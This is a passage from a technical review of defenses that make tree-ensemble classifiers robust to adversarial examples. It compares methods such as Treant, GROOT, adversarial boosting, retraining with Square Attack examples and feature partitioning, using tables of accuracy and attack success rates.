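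These results have strong support because the solver checks every possible attack within the budget. The certificate applies only to the tested inputs, under the L∞ norm and within that budget. The solver was not used in training, but it helped choose the settings on separate validation data.

Training times varied widely between hardening methods. On the fraud data, training took 0.3 seconds for an ordinary forest, 2.5 seconds for GROOT and 47 minutes for Robust Boost. Treant took 48 minutes on the 351 radar examples and could not finish on the three largest datasets within the 48 hours allowed for tuning, training and verification. For GROOT and the robust forests, checking the finished model took 10 to 100 times as long as training it. Boosted trees were generally faster to check than forests.

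Where Treant finished, its forests were no more robust than GROOT's, but Calzavara and colleagues, who designed Treant, had reported better results with a different kind of attacker. They defined rules for what the attacker could do. In the census data, for example, people could understate their education by one level or add up to four hours to their working week, and each change used up part of a budget. At the largest budget, a random forest of Treant trees still classified 84% of the census records correctly. Adversarial boosting, which trains boosted trees on adversarial examples, reached 79%, and robust trees reached 74%, about the same as always predicting the more common class.

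Treant trained its trees against the same attack rules and budget that the test used, so the comparison does not show how well they resist other kinds of attack. Within those rules, the test's results are exact because it searched every attack that could affect them. Part of Treant's lead over adversarial boosting may come from its use of a forest, since ordinary forests also held up better than ordinary boosted trees in most of these tests.

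### Training on adversarial examples

Kantchelian and colleagues introduced adversarial boosting alongside their integer program. Before adding each new tree, the method runs their greedy L0 attack on all the training images of 2s and 6s. The attack can change up to 28 of the 784 pixels to push each image as far as possible towards the wrong class. The next tree trains on both the original and the altered images, all with their correct labels. The method is for boosted trees because it relies on each tree correcting the errors of the ones before it.

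After 1,000 rounds, the hardened model had a test error of 0.20%, against 0.25% for the ordinary one. Fooling it took more pixel changes than fooling any other model in the study, including the kernel SVM. But it was easier to fool than the ordinary boosted trees when changes were measured by L1, L2 or L∞ distance.

The losses under the other norms are better established than the gain under L0. The solver could not finish on the hardened model, so Kantchelian and colleagues stopped it after an hour and reported the smallest perturbation it had found. The true minimum may be smaller, which could reduce the L0 gain but could only make the other losses worse. The L0 test also started from the result of the greedy attack used in training, and there is no proof that its final result is minimal.

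One possible reason for the losses is that a model can resist large changes to 28 pixels by basing its decision on many more pixels, all of which an L∞ attacker can change slightly. The hardened trees were also six levels deep instead of four, and the extra depth may have brought thresholds closer to the images. Kantchelian and colleagues did not separate the two effects.

Rajhans and Khawarev tried a simpler version in July 2026 that works for both random forests and boosted trees. They ran Square Attack on part of the training data at their largest budget, 0.3 standard deviations, added the results to the original data and retrained each model once. The added examples were a quarter the size of the original training set. The table shows the robustness index under Square Attack, the average accuracy over all budgets, and the corresponding average success rate.

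| Dataset | Model | Index before | Index after | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | .769 | .720 | 21% | 26% |
| Phishing | XGBoost | .372 | .755 | 62% | 23% |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | .184 | .340 | 81% | 64% |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | about .30 | about .37 | 69% | about 62% |

Retraining reduced accuracy on unmodified data by only .001 for XGBoost and .004 for the forest on phishing, and by .007 for the forest on UNSW-NB15. The XGBoost phishing model gained by far the most robustness and ended up about as robust as the forest had been before retraining.

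The phishing forest got slightly worse. Rajhans and Khawarev suggest that examples at the full budget were too aggressive for a model that was already fairly robust. The drop of .049 is about twice the difference between two of their runs on the same ordinary forest, so some of it may be chance. On UNSW-NB15, the forest improved but remained easy to fool. At a budget of .167, its accuracy rose from near zero to 32%, but at .3 it was only 7%, so about 93% of attacks succeeded.

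The main test uses the same kind of attack as the training, so the improvement may be partly specific to Square Attack. Results under the other two attacks are mixed. For the boosted model on UNSW-NB15, the index also rose by .081 under HopSkipJump and .045 under ZOO. For the forest on the same data, it did not change under HopSkipJump and rose by only .006 under ZOO, though both attacks were already weak against that forest before hardening. The study does not certify robustness, and a search through the leaves might still find adversarial examples that all three attacks miss.

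### Giving trees separate features

A different defense limits how many trees an attacker can influence. *Feature partitioning for robust tree ensembles and their certification in adversarial scenarios* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2021) assumes an L0 attacker who can change up to $b$ features by any amount. The method divides the features at random into $2b+1$ groups and trains one tree on each. Changing $b$ features can affect at most $b$ trees, so the votes of at least $b+1$ trees, a majority, stay the same. Repeating the division $r$ times gives a larger forest of $r(2b+1)$ trees, of which the attacker can affect at most $rb$.

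With nine features and $b=1$, for instance, each of three trees uses its own three features, so an attacker who changes one feature can affect only one vote. If all three trees were right, the forest still gives the correct answer, but if one was already wrong, flipping another can make the forest wrong. The guarantee therefore limits how many votes an attacker can change but doesn't ensure that the forest is accurate, and each tree has fewer features to learn from.

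The method trains each tree in a forest independently, and the tests compared these forests with ordinary random forests of about 300 trees. An exhaustive search over the thresholds determined exactly which predictions an attacker could change. The success rates below are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Dataset | Features the attacker may change | Ordinary forest: accuracy | Ordinary forest: success rate | Partitioned forest: accuracy | Partitioned forest: success rate |
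|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 1 | 94.4% | 12% | 97.2% | 11% |
| Wine | 3 | 100% | 100% | 88.9% | 31% |
| Breast cancer | 1 | 93.0% | 6% | 93.9% | 3% |
| Breast cancer | 3 | 93.0% | 34% | 93.0% | 12% |
| Spam | 1 | 92.3% | 17% | 91.8% | 9% |
| Spam | 2 | 90.2% | 50% | 86.6% | 10% |

Partitioning helped most against attackers who could change several features. On the spam data, it cut the success rate of two-feature attacks from 50% to 10%, but also lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. The wine figures are rough because the test set has only about 36 samples.

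The robust-trees method, which did well against L∞ attacks on boosted MNIST models, failed here. By changing two features, an attacker succeeded on 72% of the spam inputs that the model had classified correctly. Keeping thresholds away from the training examples gives no protection against an L0 attacker, who can move a feature as far as necessary. On the wine data, the model predicted the more common class for every input.

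Feature partitioning needs no adversarial examples for training, although Calzavara and colleagues used accuracy under attack to choose the settings. They also provide a fast certificate. For each feature, it counts the correct trees that test the feature on the input's path, and assumes that changing the feature would make them all vote wrong. The input is safe if the largest counts, one for each feature the attacker may change, add up to too few votes to change the majority. On the breast cancer dataset, they ran this check and a slightly stricter one first, and searched exhaustively only where both failed. This reduced the time per input for three changed features from about an hour to 36 seconds. The fast certificate also guaranteed reasonable accuracy on pairs of MNIST digits when an attacker could change more than 20 pixels.

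Memarzadehsaghezi, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, also train classifiers on different sets of features, but their sets overlap. They rank the features by how much an existing model depends on them and by how little its accuracy changes when random noise is added to them. Each new classifier trains on some of the top-ranked features, with noise added to the data, and a random third of the classifiers answers each query. Half of the feature sets come from the same combined ranking, and all of those sets contain its top feature. Changing that one feature can therefore affect at least half of the classifiers, which feature partitioning is designed to prevent.

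The success rate of a label-only attack fell from 100% against the original model to 32.49% against the ensemble, while accuracy on unmodified data rose from 94.2% to 96.5%. Random selection contributed little, since the rate without it was 35.63%. Training used random noise rather than the attack used in testing, and no certificate rules out stronger attacks. More importantly for forests, the original model was an SVM, and the data were 600 artificial points with ten features. The method could in principle use trees, but the experiments report no results for a random forest or boosted trees.
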